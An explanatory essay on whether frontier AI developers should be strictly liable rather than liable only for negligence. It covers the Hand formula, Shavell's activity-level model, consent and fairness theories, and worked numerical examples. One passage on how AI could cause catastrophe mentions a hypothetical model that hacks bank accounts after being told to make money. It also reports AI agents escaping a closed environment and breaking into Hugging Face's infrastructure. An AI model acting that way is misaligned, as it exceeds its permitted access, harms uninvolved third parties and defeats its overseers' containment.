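# Strict liability for risks imposed without consent, and its application to catastrophic AI harm

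## The two liability rules and the argument in outline

Strict liability is a rule of tort law under which whoever causes a harm must pay for it, whether or not they took reasonable care. Under negligence, the more common rule, they pay only if the harm resulted from their failure to take reasonable care. Negligence covers most everyday activities, including driving and medicine, while strict liability covers a few, such as blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals. Some legal scholars and campaigners would extend strict liability to the development of the most powerful AI models. Their argument requires both that the people at risk never agreed to the risk and that much of it remains even when the developer is careful.

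Ramakrishnan (2026), a law professor at Yale, writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. Ramakrishnan thinks it should remain the main rule, but reports that scholars who want to replace it appear to outnumber its defenders.

### What a plaintiff must prove

A tort is an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to a person or property, and for which the injured person can sue. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes of tort law: to compensate people for injuries, to deter harmful conduct and to punish wrongdoers. The choice between negligence and strict liability mainly affects compensation and deterrence.

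A plaintiff who sues in negligence must prove duty, breach, damage and causation. Suppose a driver looks at a phone and hits a cyclist, breaking the cyclist's leg. Drivers owe other road users a duty of reasonable care, and looking at the phone breaches it. The broken leg is the damage. (Courts are less willing to hear claims for purely financial losses, such as lost revenue.) To prove causation, the cyclist must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which usually means the driver could reasonably have anticipated that kind of injury.

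*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes the duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. So negligence already protects nonusers, the people harmed by an AI system who neither used it nor had a contract with its developer or deployer. But they must prove breach, and a developer that took reasonable care did not breach its duty.

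Under strict liability, the plaintiff must prove every element of negligence except breach. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, limits the rule to foreseeable harms that arise from whatever makes the activity inherently dangerous. If a quarry's blasting throws a rock through a neighbour's roof, the quarry is liable however careful it was. But if the quarry's delivery van hits the neighbour, the neighbour has to prove negligence, because the harm did not arise from the dangers of blasting.

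### The Hand formula

The best-known answer to how much care is reasonable comes from a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, carrying flour, lay at a pier in New York harbour. After a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines, six barges broke loose together, and a tanker's propeller tore a hole in the *Anna C*. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left the evening before, so nobody was on board to notice the leak.

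The barge's owner wanted full compensation, and the court had to decide whether the owner was itself at fault for leaving the barge empty. The judge, Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, made the answer depend on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is at fault if

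B < PL,

that is, if the precaution costs less than the probability of harm times its size. Hand put no figures on any of the three. He reasoned that in a crowded wartime harbour, where tugs were constantly shifting barges about, someone should have been aboard during daylight working hours, and the court cut the owner's compensation for the sinking.

Economists apply the formula one precaution at a time and read PL as the expected harm the precaution would prevent. In an invented example, a firm blasts rock near a house, and an accident would do $500,000 of damage. The firm can cover the charges with heavy mats for $3,000. For another $4,000, it can also use smaller charges and work more slowly.

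| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Mats | $3,000 | 0.5% | $2,500 | $5,500 |
| Mats and smaller charges | $7,000 | 0.1% | $500 | $7,500 |

The formula requires the mats, which cost $3,000 and prevent $7,500 of expected harm, but not the smaller charges, which cost $4,000 and prevent only $2,000. A firm that uses the mats has taken reasonable care, but about one job in 200 will still wreck the house. The expected harm that remains after reasonable care, $2,500 per job, is the residual risk. Under negligence, the owner of a wrecked house cannot prove breach and bears the whole $500,000 loss, while under strict liability the firm pays it.

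Both rules give this firm a reason to buy the mats and no reason to buy the smaller charges. Under negligence, spending $3,000 on mats frees it from an expected $10,000 in damages. Under strict liability, it bears the total in the last column, which is lowest with mats alone. The care level, meaning how carefully the firm does each job, is the same under both rules, provided that courts measure reasonable care correctly.

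A job costs the firm $3,000 under negligence and $5,500 under strict liability. Suppose that a job is worth $4,000 to the firm before it pays for safety, and nothing to anyone else. Under negligence the firm takes the job and gains $1,000, while the owner of the house bears an expected loss of $2,500. Under strict liability the firm turns the job down, and the two of them together are $1,500 better off than under negligence. So the rule can change the activity level, meaning how much of an activity people carry out, if any. The legal economist Steven Shavell modelled this effect in 1980.

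Courts rarely apply Hand's formula to the decision to undertake an activity in the first place, though in principle they could. In the blasting example, skipping the job would cost the firm $1,000 and prevent $2,500 of expected harm, so under the formula going ahead would count as a breach. Weil's example is a driver who hits a pedestrian with an SUV. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to others or whether a smaller car would have done. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow with AI, checking whether a developer followed established safety practices but not whether it should have built or released the model at all.

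### Products liability and vicarious liability

Two other doctrines make defendants pay without proof of their own carelessness, and discussions of AI often confuse them with strict liability for an activity.

Products liability covers commercial sellers of defective products. The plaintiff need not show negligence, but must show that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury. Proving a design defect can come close to proving negligence. As the policy writer Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, the American Law Institute's influential 1998 guidance for judges recommended weighing a design's risks against its utility. Strict liability for an activity requires no defect, so it can cover damage from rock thrown by dynamite that worked exactly as its maker intended. No state court has clearly settled whether software is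 a product, Ramakrishnan writes, and even if AI models count as products, products liability will not cover many harms that occur without a commercial sale.

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for a tort that another commits. If an employee carelessly crashes a company car while on company business, the employer owes damages even if it hired, trained and supervised the driver well. But if the employee drove carefully and still crashed, the employer owes nothing, because the employee committed no tort. Under strict liability, by contrast, a blasting firm pays even when none of its workers did anything wrong. Some scholars would extend vicarious liability to AI by treating the model somewhat like an employee. A court would then have to decide whether the model's own conduct was negligent or otherwise tortious, and Ramakrishnan considers that standard hard to define for a machine.

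### How AI could cause catastrophic harm

Catastrophic harm means mass death or injury, or damage in the billions of dollars or more. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, could contribute to it in several ways. Someone may deliberately misuse a model to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Ramakrishnan reports that in June 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A model may also act against its developer's intentions. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a model that starts hacking into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. If thieves steal a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, or the developer publishes them, other people can run the model beyond the developer's control and remove its safeguards. Finally, harm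 can start with a model in use inside the company, where developers deploy their most powerful systems to speed up AI research. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a closed environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI (2026) lists this among several containment failures from that summer.

That breach was far from a catastrophe, but its victim had no dealings with the system that did the damage, and neither would most victims of a catastrophe. The choice of doctrine also matters because it affects which routes are covered. Products liability would miss theft and internal use because neither involves a sale. Negligence covers every route, but only where the developer was careless.

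### The argument

The case for strict liability runs as follows.

1. Nonusers bear the risk of the activity and cannot bargain over it.
2. Reasonable care leaves a large residual risk.
3. Negligence does not charge the actor for that residual risk.
4. So too much of the activity takes place, and its victims carry the cost.
5. Frontier AI development meets the conditions in premises 1 and 2.

If all five hold, frontier developers should be strictly liable for the catastrophic harm that they cause to nonusers.

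The argument for strict liability requires both that care cannot remove the risk and that the people exposed to it have not consented. A passer-by never agreed to the risk that a flowerpot will fall from a balcony, but a householder who fixes the pot properly removes nearly all of that risk. Almost every injury will therefore involve carelessness, for which the householder is already liable in negligence, so strict liability would add little. In heart surgery, by contrast, a large risk remains even with the best surgeon, but the patient can learn of it beforehand, can refuse, and expects a benefit in return. When care cannot remove the risk and the people exposed to it have no part in the transaction, little except regulation, reputation or conscience makes the actor take the remaining risk into account without strict liability.

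In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) puts premise 1 in terms of markets. Users harmed by an AI system can switch to a competitor or demand compensation, and the threat of losing them gives the company some reason to invest in safety. Third parties have no such leverage, and they bear many of the costs while the company and its customers get the benefits.

Premise 3 follows from the definition of breach, and the blasting case illustrates it. Premise 4 is more open to attack, because only the firm gained from the job in that case. Suppose the job also brings the town $2,000 in benefits that nobody pays the firm for. The job is now worth $6,000 in total, against a total cost of $5,500, so it should go ahead. A strictly liable firm would still refuse it, because the firm collects only $4,000. Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability for AI is that developers who pay for all the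 harm but capture only part of the benefit may likewise withhold useful capabilities from the public. Premise 4 also requires that the actor can pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that damages cannot give a company a financial reason to avoid the part of a harm that exceeds what the company is worth.

Premise 5 is a factual claim, and much of the dispute is about its second half. Some older activities clearly pose serious risks even when people are careful; Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* gives blasting and the handling of nuclear waste as examples. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, places frontier AI in the same class. The findings of its model bill include an "inability to eliminate that risk through reasonable care", wording that resembles the legal test for abnormally dangerous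 activities. However, a finding in a campaigner's draft law is only an assertion, and this one sets a low bar, since almost every activity, including driving, carries some risk even when done with care. Premise 2 therefore requires the remaining risk to be large. Weil's reason to expect a large remaining risk is that nobody has yet solved the technical problem of making advanced AI reliably safe, so a developer could follow every known best practice and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid.

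## Why it matters that victims did not consent

### What contracts can settle

Weil argued that users can put market pressure on a company but third parties cannot. Users can refuse to pay its price or accept its terms, while third parties have no purchase or contract to refuse.

Take an invented AI company that could add a safety feature at a cost of $50 per customer per year.

| Expected harm per customer per year | Without the feature | With the feature |
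|---|---|---|
| To the customer | $35 | $10 |
| To nonusers | $220 | $40 |

The feature is worth including because it costs $50 and prevents $205 of expected harm. But even a well-informed customer who thought only of their own safety would pay no more than $25 extra for it. If the company were not liable to anyone, it would leave the feature out. Negligence liability solves this problem, because leaving out the feature is a breach under the Hand formula.

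Negligence liability does not cover the risk that remains once the feature is in place. The customer's $10 still affects the company, because informed customers consider it when deciding whether the service is worth its price, but nobody in the transaction considers the nonusers' $40. The lack of a contract is therefore a reason for some kind of tort liability, but it is a reason for strict liability only where reasonable care leaves nonusers with a substantial risk.

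Dean Ball would instead let contracts govern most harm from AI. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball imagines AI agents negotiating terms for each business that wants to use an AI system. The developer might cover millions of dollars in losses for routine office automation, and accept far less of the risk from a hospital than from a florist. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance policies, and developers that took part would get a shield against tort claims. Ball prefers contracts mainly because the parties can agree on how to divide the risks, while tort suits work like a casino in which a few plaintiffs win large sums.

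Ball admits that consumers today have almost no power to negotiate software contracts, in which developers routinely disclaim all liability. Someone who clicks "accept" has given only weak consent. Still, they could have declined the product, whereas nonusers are never asked to accept its risks.

Ball's contracts would include provisions for compensating bystanders. But bystanders take no part in the negotiation, and neither party has a reason of its own to be generous to them. An unsigned reader comment beneath the essay adds that the terms bystanders would accept depend on what tort law would give them without a contract. Contracts therefore cannot replace a tort rule for bystanders, because any bargain with them would need one as its starting point. Lawmakers could require developers to pay bystanders fixed compensation, but they would still have to choose between negligence and strict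 liability.

Ball also concedes that the scheme probably does not cover catastrophic risks, such as an accidental pandemic that begins with a drug company's AI-assisted research. Ball suggests addressing those risks through technical standards or a collective insurance scheme like the nuclear industry's. Ball doubts that liability of any kind would do much to reduce them, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs.

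### The fairness arguments

The contract argument is about incentives, but other arguments hold that leaving the loss with a nonuser is unfair regardless of how it affects behaviour. The best known is from *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972), which proposes that people have a right to damages when they are injured by a risk greater than, and different in kind from, the risks they impose in return. Such a risk is nonreciprocal. For example, a pilot endangers people living under the flight path, who pose no comparable risk to the pilot. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other damages if they collide without carelessness.

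This test rests on the principle, which Fletcher adapted from the philosopher John Rawls, that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. People must put up with the background risks that they all create for one another, such as those from keeping dogs and cats. Strict liability for those risks would achieve little, because each person would exchange the chance of suffering a loss for the chance of paying for someone else's. But a person who keeps a tiger takes security away from the neighbours without giving up any in return, and damages compensate the neighbours for that lost security.

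The test depends on what other people in the area are doing. In an English case from the 1860s, water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine, and the courts held the reservoir's owner liable without finding him careless. Fletcher thinks the mine's owner would have lost if both properties had been in textile country, where many mills and reservoirs threatened one another with flooding. On this account, reciprocity connects to consent because people who take part in a risky activity waive some of their own security. The miners had waived nothing, because reservoirs were not part of their way of life.

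Fletcher would excuse some people who impose nonreciprocal risks, including those who could not have known of the danger. In a Utah case, blasting frightened mother mink on a farm into killing 230 of their young, and the court refused damages because nobody would have anticipated this. Frontier developers could not easily plead ignorance of catastrophic misuse because, as Ramakrishnan notes, severe misuse is among the main risks they have publicly pledged to reduce.

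Keating (2001) argues in *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability* that those who profit from imposing a risk should pay for the accidents that result from it. Over many years, an activity predictably causes some accidents despite reasonable care. Under negligence, whoever happens to be injured bears the losses from those accidents. Under Keating's approach, the firm would pay first, then spread the cost among its owners and customers through lower profits and higher prices.

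An English court made a similar argument in 1880. In *Powell v. Fall*, sparks from a steam engine on a public road had set fire to a haystack. In a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, the court reasoned that anyone who uses a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does. If the machine earns enough to cover the damage, the owner can afford to pay. If it does not, its use "is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". The first half of this argument is about fairness and resembles Keating's. The second half treats liability as a test of whether the activity is worth carrying on, which works only if the owner's earnings reflect what the machine is worth to everyone.

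Fletcher rejects loss spreading as a reason for liability because he argues that liability should depend on what defendants have done, not on whether they can afford to pay. In *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, Keating (1997) accepts that standard but replies that imposing risks for gain is something the enterprise has done. Keating concludes that strict liability is fairer than negligence, provided the enterprise can spread the cost of accidents across the people who benefit from the risk. An AI company could spread the cost of a thousand frauds over millions of subscribers, but it could not spread a loss larger than everything it owns and everything its customers would pay combined.

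Keating's principle also supports more than strict liability to nonusers. Keating traces it to the workers' compensation laws of the early twentieth century, which made employers pay for workplace injuries without proof of fault. Workers have contracts with their employers, so the lack of a contract cannot have justified those laws. Applied consistently, the principle would seem to make AI companies strictly liable to their users too. Fletcher's test separates users from nonusers better, because Fletcher treats injuries within a bargaining relationship, such as those of patients or customers, as raising different questions of fairness.

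### The rule for people who seek a benefit

US law makes this kind of distinction within strict liability. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, a guide to the law that judges often follow, would make people strictly liable for harm from wild animals and from abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Section 24 makes an exception. Simons, in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, quotes the 2005 draft, under which strict liability does not protect people who approached the animal or activity "for the purpose of securing some benefit from that contact or that proximity".

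The draft's examples distinguish victims who consented to a risk from those who did not. A zoo is strictly liable if an animal escapes and injures someone who lives nearby, but a visitor injured by the same animal must prove negligence. Some states make airlines strictly liable when a crash damages property on the ground, but passengers must prove negligence. A landowner who asks a firm to blast on their land has no strict liability claim if the blast damages their own buildings.

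As Simons stresses, the visitor, the passenger and the landowner can still sue for negligence under the exception, so they accept only the risk that remains when the other party is careful. The same distinction applied to AI would leave users with negligence claims and give nonusers claims in strict liability.

Section 24 also bears on a nonuser who benefits from AI in other ways. Suppose that the zoo's neighbour visits every weekend, and one night a tiger climbs through the neighbour's bedroom window and injures them in their sleep. On the draft's wording, the zoo is still strictly liable, because the injury did not result from the neighbour seeking to enjoy the zoo. Similarly, a person who plans meals with a chatbot would count as an outsider if a stranger used an AI model to shut down the local power grid.

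### Pedestrians and cars

Negligence law governs driving accidents even though pedestrians do not consent to the risks cars impose on them. In Simons's example, a driver who has a heart attack at the wheel and hits a pedestrian owes nothing because the driver was not careless. A California court likewise refused to hold a driver strictly liable for a crash during an epileptic seizure because the driver had taken reasonable care to control the seizures.

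The Restatement's explanation is that so many people drive that they impose the risk on one another. This is true of two drivers, and roughly true of a pedestrian who drives on other days, if risks taken at different times can offset each other, which Fletcher left as an open problem. It is not true of people who never drive. Fletcher says that motoring imposes a nonreciprocal risk on pedestrians, and lists it with air pollution and oil spills as a case where courts have to choose between the victim's claim and the general good.

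The law of driving therefore shows that courts do not impose strict liability merely because victims did not consent. The second condition, a large residual risk, helps explain why. If careful driving removes most of the danger, as fixing the flowerpot does, the uncompensated risk that remains may be small enough to count among the background risks of living near other people. This fits Fletcher's theory, in which a risk is nonreciprocal only if it clearly exceeds that background. A large residual risk is therefore part of what makes it unfair to impose a risk without consent.

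Simons suspects that people "too readily assume, or pretend" that careful driving eliminates the risk. If careful driving leaves a substantial risk, the law's treatment of pedestrians may be an injustice, tolerated because cars are so useful and common. Anyone who relies on Fletcher to argue that AI developers should be strictly liable should be prepared to say the same about drivers who injure people who never drive.

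### People who benefit from AI or use it themselves

Many people who have never dealt with a particular AI company still gain from its work, for instance through cheaper services or better medicine. Others use a competitor's model. Both facts seem to weaken the claim that the risk is one-sided.

Fletcher saw that whether risks are reciprocal depends on how broadly one describes the activity. If one person keeps a dog and a neighbor keeps a cat, the risks presumably offset each other, but Fletcher was unsure about driving a car and riding a bicycle, or playing baseball in the street and hunting quail in the woods. Fletcher also asked whether crop dusting becomes reciprocal once half the community does it, and found no precise answer. In the case of AI, a large share of the victims may take part in the activity if it is described as "using AI", but almost none do if it is described as "training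 frontier models".

The narrower description fits Fletcher's theory better because the theory compares the risks people impose, not the technologies they use. Someone who drafts emails with a chatbot does not expose the developer, or anyone else, to anything like the risk of a pandemic. The comparison is harder between companies. Hugging Face, the victim of the July 2026 breach, may impose some risk of its own because it lets other people download models they could misuse. The balance could also shift over time. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers, and if ordinary businesses come to run systems that could seriously harm other businesses, the risks among them will be more like those among drivers.

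Shared benefits are a more serious difficulty, because one reason for strict liability is that the risk-taker gains at the victim's expense. As Simons points out, everyone might be said to benefit even from blasting, since it makes buildings cheaper. If benefit is defined that broadly, no activity would qualify for strict liability. Simons therefore distinguishes how valuable an activity is from how widely its benefits spread, since a highly valuable activity can still enrich only a few people. But AI's benefits may turn out to be both large and widespread, which would weaken this argument for holding AI developers strictly liable.

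But widespread benefits are a poor reason to leave the loss with the victims. By Keating's principle, the people who benefit should share the cost, so if nearly everyone benefits, nearly everyone should contribute. Under negligence, the few people harmed by the accident bear the whole cost. Strict liability spreads it at least among the developer's investors and customers. A tax-funded compensation scheme would spread it further, and might be fairer still. Where damages would ruin a useful activity, Fletcher thought the just response was a subsidy or public compensation, rather than leaving victims with nothing. So the fairness argument gives a strong reason for someone other than the victim to pay, but a weaker reason why it must be the developer.

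### Democratic permission

A legislature might consent to a risk on everyone's behalf. Elected representatives routinely decide which dangers to allow, and nobody expects an airport to get consent from every household under its flight paths. If representatives allow frontier AI development, the people at risk have agreed to it in the only way that is practical in a large society.

But permission to carry on an activity does not settle who pays for its accidents. Fletcher thought that society's interests may often require some people to bear more risk than others, and that this is exactly when they should be compensated. In *Powell v. Fall*, Parliament had already allowed steam engines on the roads, but the statutes preserved the right to sue for the damage they did. Legislatures can also limit that right. Ball cites the Covid vaccine, whose makers benefit from a liability waiver.

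A waiver of that kind for AI would be clear democratic permission to leave losses with the victims, but merely not banning AI development does not give that permission. Even an explicit waiver could give permission only on behalf of the country that passed it, and a pandemic or a self-spreading computer attack could harm people in other countries who had no vote on it.

### Whether payment can replace consent

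A deeper objection is that strict liability does not require consent either. A developer may still impose the risk on anyone, so long as it pays for any harm afterwards. According to this objection, if consent is what matters, the developer should have to get it first.

The standard terms for this problem come from Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, others can take something only by buying it at a price the owner accepts. This rule protects a house against private buyers, since the owner can refuse any offer. Under a liability rule, which gives weaker protection, others may take or destroy something without permission if they pay a price set by a court or other official body. A house has only this protection against a government that compulsorily buys it to build a road.

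The choice between negligence and strict liability can be put in the same terms. Suppose a developer has taken reasonable care and some risk remains.

| Rule | May the developer impose the residual risk? | What does it owe the people it harms? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes | Nothing |
| Strict liability | Yes | Damages set by a court |
| Property rule | Only if everyone at risk agrees | Whatever they agreed to accept |

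Calabresi and Melamed gave a practical reason for using liability rules for accidents. Under a property rule, a driver would have to negotiate with every person the car might hit and buy the right to injure them. The bargaining would cost so much that it would end many worthwhile activities. Each person would also have a veto, which some would use to hold out for more money. Under the same rule, a frontier AI developer would have to bargain with most of the world. On this view, damages are the best available estimate of the price people would have accepted if they could have bargained. Fletcher took much the same position on grounds of fairness, calling compensation a "surrogate" for equal security and denying that victims should be able to stop the activity.

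The philosopher Robert Nozick was less satisfied with payment after the fact. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks why a society should not permit any violation of a person's rights as long as the violator pays full compensation. One of his answers is that if anyone could break another person's arm and pay for it, people would live in fear of attack, and those who were never attacked would receive nothing for their fear. Another is that full compensation only returns victims to where they started, so the violator keeps all the gain from the exchange. In a voluntary sale, the victims could have held out for a share of that gain.

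Nozick set out three possible rules for actions that only risk harm: prohibit the action, allow it if the actor pays those who are actually harmed, or allow it if the actor pays everyone who runs the risk. The second rule is strict liability. Nozick did not reject it in every case. He held, for example, that society should permit a polluting activity if those who gain from it would pay enough to compensate those it harms. Keating reads these passages as leaving room for the idea that enterprises should pay for their accidents.

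Death is the hardest case for any rule based on payment. Relatives can sue, and their claims may deter the company, but no payment compensates the person who died. Nozick pointed out that if an injury cannot be compensated, a rule that permits it only on payment of full compensation in effect forbids it.

Paying everyone at risk in advance would avoid this problem, since the people who later die would have been paid while alive. Suppose, for illustration, that people would accept $10 each for a one-in-a-million chance of death, and that a model exposes all eight billion people on Earth to that chance. The developer would owe $80 billion before anything had gone wrong.

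Now suppose the developer must pay only for actual deaths, at the equivalent rate of $10 million each. If the deaths would come from separate accidents, about 8,000 people would die and the developer would again owe about $80 billion. But if there is a one-in-a-million chance of a single event that kills everyone, the developer will almost certainly pay nothing, and if the event happens, nobody will be left to sue. The risk to each person is the same in both cases, yet in the second, strict liability neither compensates victims nor gives the developer a reason to take care. Less extreme disasters would leave survivors who could sue, though the company might be unable to pay them.

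For the worst harms, the fairness argument favours prohibiting the activity, or at least requiring public permission before it starts, over relying on liability. It cannot justify prohibiting every risk of death, since that would rule out driving, flying and most medicine, so it needs a threshold. Nozick thought it hard to set that threshold within a theory of rights. But an advocate of strict liability who appeals to equal security still has to explain why a developer may impose a risk of mass death in return for damages that most of the victims could never collect.

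### When the stakes are very large

Ramakrishnan regards justice between the injurer and the injured as central to tort law, but gives it a small role in choosing between strict liability and negligence for frontier AI. When the risk is as large as a biological catastrophe, Ramakrishnan argues, the total harm prevented and benefit provided may plausibly outweigh fairness between the parties to a lawsuit. If one rule made a pandemic even slightly less likely than the other, that difference could matter more than who would pay afterwards. Ramakrishnan adds that both the law and ordinary moral thought are deeply divided about when fairness favours strict liability over negligence. The treatment of pedestrians is one example.

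Ramakrishnan also considers people who are not party to the lawsuit. If strict liability led developers to withhold tools that defend against cyberattacks, some people would suffer attacks that those tools could have stopped. They did not consent to that risk either, so a theory that protects individuals from risks they never accepted has to count them too. Their complaint is weaker in one respect, because the developer has failed to help them, whereas it has helped cause the injuries of its own victims.

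Under Ramakrishnan's argument from scale, the choice between negligence and strict liability depends mainly on which rule leads to less harm and more benefit overall. Strict liability might do better on that test, so the argument does not by itself favour negligence. Fairness would decide the matter only if the two rules were about equal. It matters more in smaller disasters, where the company can pay and most of the victims survive to be compensated.

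## How liability rules affect the amount of a risky activity

Economists expect strict liability to reduce harm mainly because it discourages activities that are not worth their risks. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) turned this idea into a mathematical model that later work builds on.

### Shavell's model

The simplest case is a unilateral accident, in which only the injurer can affect the risk, as when a water main bursts and floods a basement or a plane crashes into a house. The injurer chooses how much care to take on each occasion (x, measured in dollars) and how often to carry on the activity (s). Each occasion carries a probability p(x) of an accident that does L dollars of harm, and more care lowers that probability. The activity is worth u(s) to the injurer, and each additional occasion adds less value than the one before.

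Shavell takes the law's aim to be the largest possible total of benefits minus the costs of care and accidents. That total is

u(s) − s[x + p(x)L].

(Shavell's own notation is more general. This version assumes that the cost of care is the same on every occasion.)

The expression in square brackets is the full cost of doing the activity once, including both spending on care and the expected harm that remains. The best care level, x*, minimizes this cost. At that level, another dollar of care would prevent exactly a dollar of expected harm, which is the Hand formula applied to the last dollar spent. The activity should then expand until the benefit of one more unit equals its full cost, x* + p(x*)L.

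Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both the care and the harm, so the injurer's profit is u(s) − s[x + p(x)L]. This is also the quantity the law is meant to maximise, so a self-interested injurer chooses the best levels of both care and activity.

Suppose that courts applying a negligence rule set the standard of reasonable care at x*. An injurer who meets the standard pays x* per unit of activity and owes no damages. An injurer who falls short pays for their care plus all the harm, which always costs more than meeting the standard. So the injurer takes reasonable care but expands the activity until another unit is worth only x*, ignoring the residual risk, p(x*)L. In Shavell's example, people who drive carefully will still go for a drive on a whim, because they pay nothing for the danger to pedestrians.

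Liability rules affect how much of a risky activity businesses carry out by changing their prices. Strictly liable taxi firms would add the expected cost of pedestrians' injuries to their fares, and people would take fewer taxis. Under negligence, careful firms don't pay for those injuries, so fares are too low and people take too many taxis.

### Four model releases

Suppose a developer could release four AI models. They are worth $10 million, $7 million, $3 million and $2 million to the developer, and nothing to anyone else. Without care, each release would cause $8 million of expected harm to nonusers. Reasonable care costs $1 million per release and cuts the expected harm to $3 million.

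| Value of the release ($ million) | Value minus care | Value minus care and remaining harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 |
| All four | 18 | 6 |

The middle column shows the developer's profit under negligence. All four releases are profitable, so the developer makes them all and earns $18 million. Nonusers bear $12 million of expected harm, which leaves a social gain of $6 million.

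Under strict liability, the last column shows the developer's profit. The developer makes only the first two releases, and the social gain rises to $9 million. The developer's profit falls by half, also to $9 million, and nonusers lose nothing if damages fully compensate them.

The extra $3 million comes entirely from the two releases that no longer happen. If all four were worth more than $4 million, the developer would make them all under either rule, and strict liability would change only who paid for the harm. The same may be true of frontier AI if it is worth far more to its developers than the damages they expect to pay. Weil argues that fears for innovation are overstated because, if AI is as promising as its supporters think, developers will still have strong reasons to invest in it after paying for its risks. If so, strict liability may also prevent few releases. Its effect on activity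 would come mainly from marginal decisions, such as whether to launch now or in six months, how many copies of a model to run, and whether to offer its most dangerous capabilities to everyone.

Courts that apply negligence could partly correct the problem by demanding too much care. Shavell shows that, when courts cannot control the activity level directly, the best standard of care is usually stricter than x*. Suppose a court also required a precaution that costs $1.5 million per release but prevents only $1 million of harm. The developer's cost would rise to $2.5 million per release, so it would drop the release worth $2 million. The social gain would rise from $6 million to $6.5 million, still well short of $9 million.

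Shavell also mentions combining negligence with a tax on the activity. Here the right tax would be $3 million per release, but the government would have to estimate each model's residual risk in advance. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks this would be difficult, because it is much harder to measure how much a particular action by an AI lab adds to the total risk than how much a ton of carbon dioxide adds to climate change. Liability requires no official estimate, since courts charge only for harm that has happened. But the developer still has to make its own estimate. If it wrongly believes that each careful release carries only $500,000 of expected harm, it will make all four releases even under strict liability.

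Shavell's result depends on the simplifying assumptions that lawsuits cost nothing, that courts measure reasonable care correctly, and that people care only about average gains and losses, not about the risk of a very large loss. Shavell also says that the model cannot explain why negligence is the dominant rule in Anglo-American and Western European law, since strict liability does better in the model at least as often as negligence. One possible explanation is that wider liability would bring too many costly disputes.

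The result also changes when the victims are customers, because informed customers already consider the remaining risk when deciding how much to buy. But diners who underestimate the risk of food poisoning at a careful restaurant will eat out too often under a negligence rule. Under strict liability, the price of the meal would include the expected cost of food poisoning, whatever the diners believed. Similarly, people who underestimate the danger an AI product poses to them will use it too much under a negligence rule.

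### When victims can also reduce the risk

In a bilateral accident, victims affect the risk too. Pedestrians can look before they cross the road, and they can also walk less.

If drivers always had to pay for pedestrians' injuries, pedestrians would have less reason to be careful. Shavell therefore pairs strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, under which careless victims recover nothing. (Most US states now reduce a careless victim's damages instead.) The defence gives pedestrians a reason to be careful but no reason to walk less, since careful pedestrians can expect full compensation however far they walk. Under a negligence rule, by contrast, pedestrians bear the losses that careful drivers cause, so pedestrians limit their walking but drivers drive too much.

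Shavell proved that no liability rule can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity. Suppose careful drivers pay for some fraction of the harm and careful pedestrians bear the rest. Drivers will drive the right amount only if they pay for all of it, and pedestrians will walk the right amount only if they bear all of it, but these conditions cannot both hold. Strict liability with the defence is therefore better than negligence only when limiting injurers' activity is more important than limiting victims' activity.

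Shavell thinks this helps explain why the law makes people strictly liable for blasting and wild animals. The injurer is doing something distinctive and dangerous, while the victims are going about their lives. Shavell suggests that the same reasoning might justify Fletcher's rule for nonreciprocal risks, though Fletcher would probably reject this justification because he objected to resting liability on social costs and benefits. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell argues that strict liability should cover common dangerous activities too, and that its advantage in controlling injurers' behaviour usually outweighs negligence's advantage in controlling victims' behaviour.

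### What nonusers can do about AI risks

Nonusers can do little to avoid an engineered pandemic before it starts. People catch infections at work, at school and in shops, and nobody would want the law to encourage them to give up these activities in case someone misuses an AI model. Once people know of an outbreak, they can wear masks, stay at home or get vaccinated if a vaccine exists. Strict liability weakens their reasons to take these precautions only to the extent that they expect damages to make up for the harm. Money cannot compensate a person for dying, so the prospect of damages would hardly discourage them from protecting themselves.

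Attacks on infrastructure are different because some of the victims run the systems under attack. A household can buy a torch and store some water, but an electricity company can install updates that fix known software flaws, keep backups, and separate its control systems from its office network. Strict liability need not excuse poor security, because a defence based on the victim's own negligence would reduce or eliminate the company's claim if it had left a serious flaw unpatched for months.

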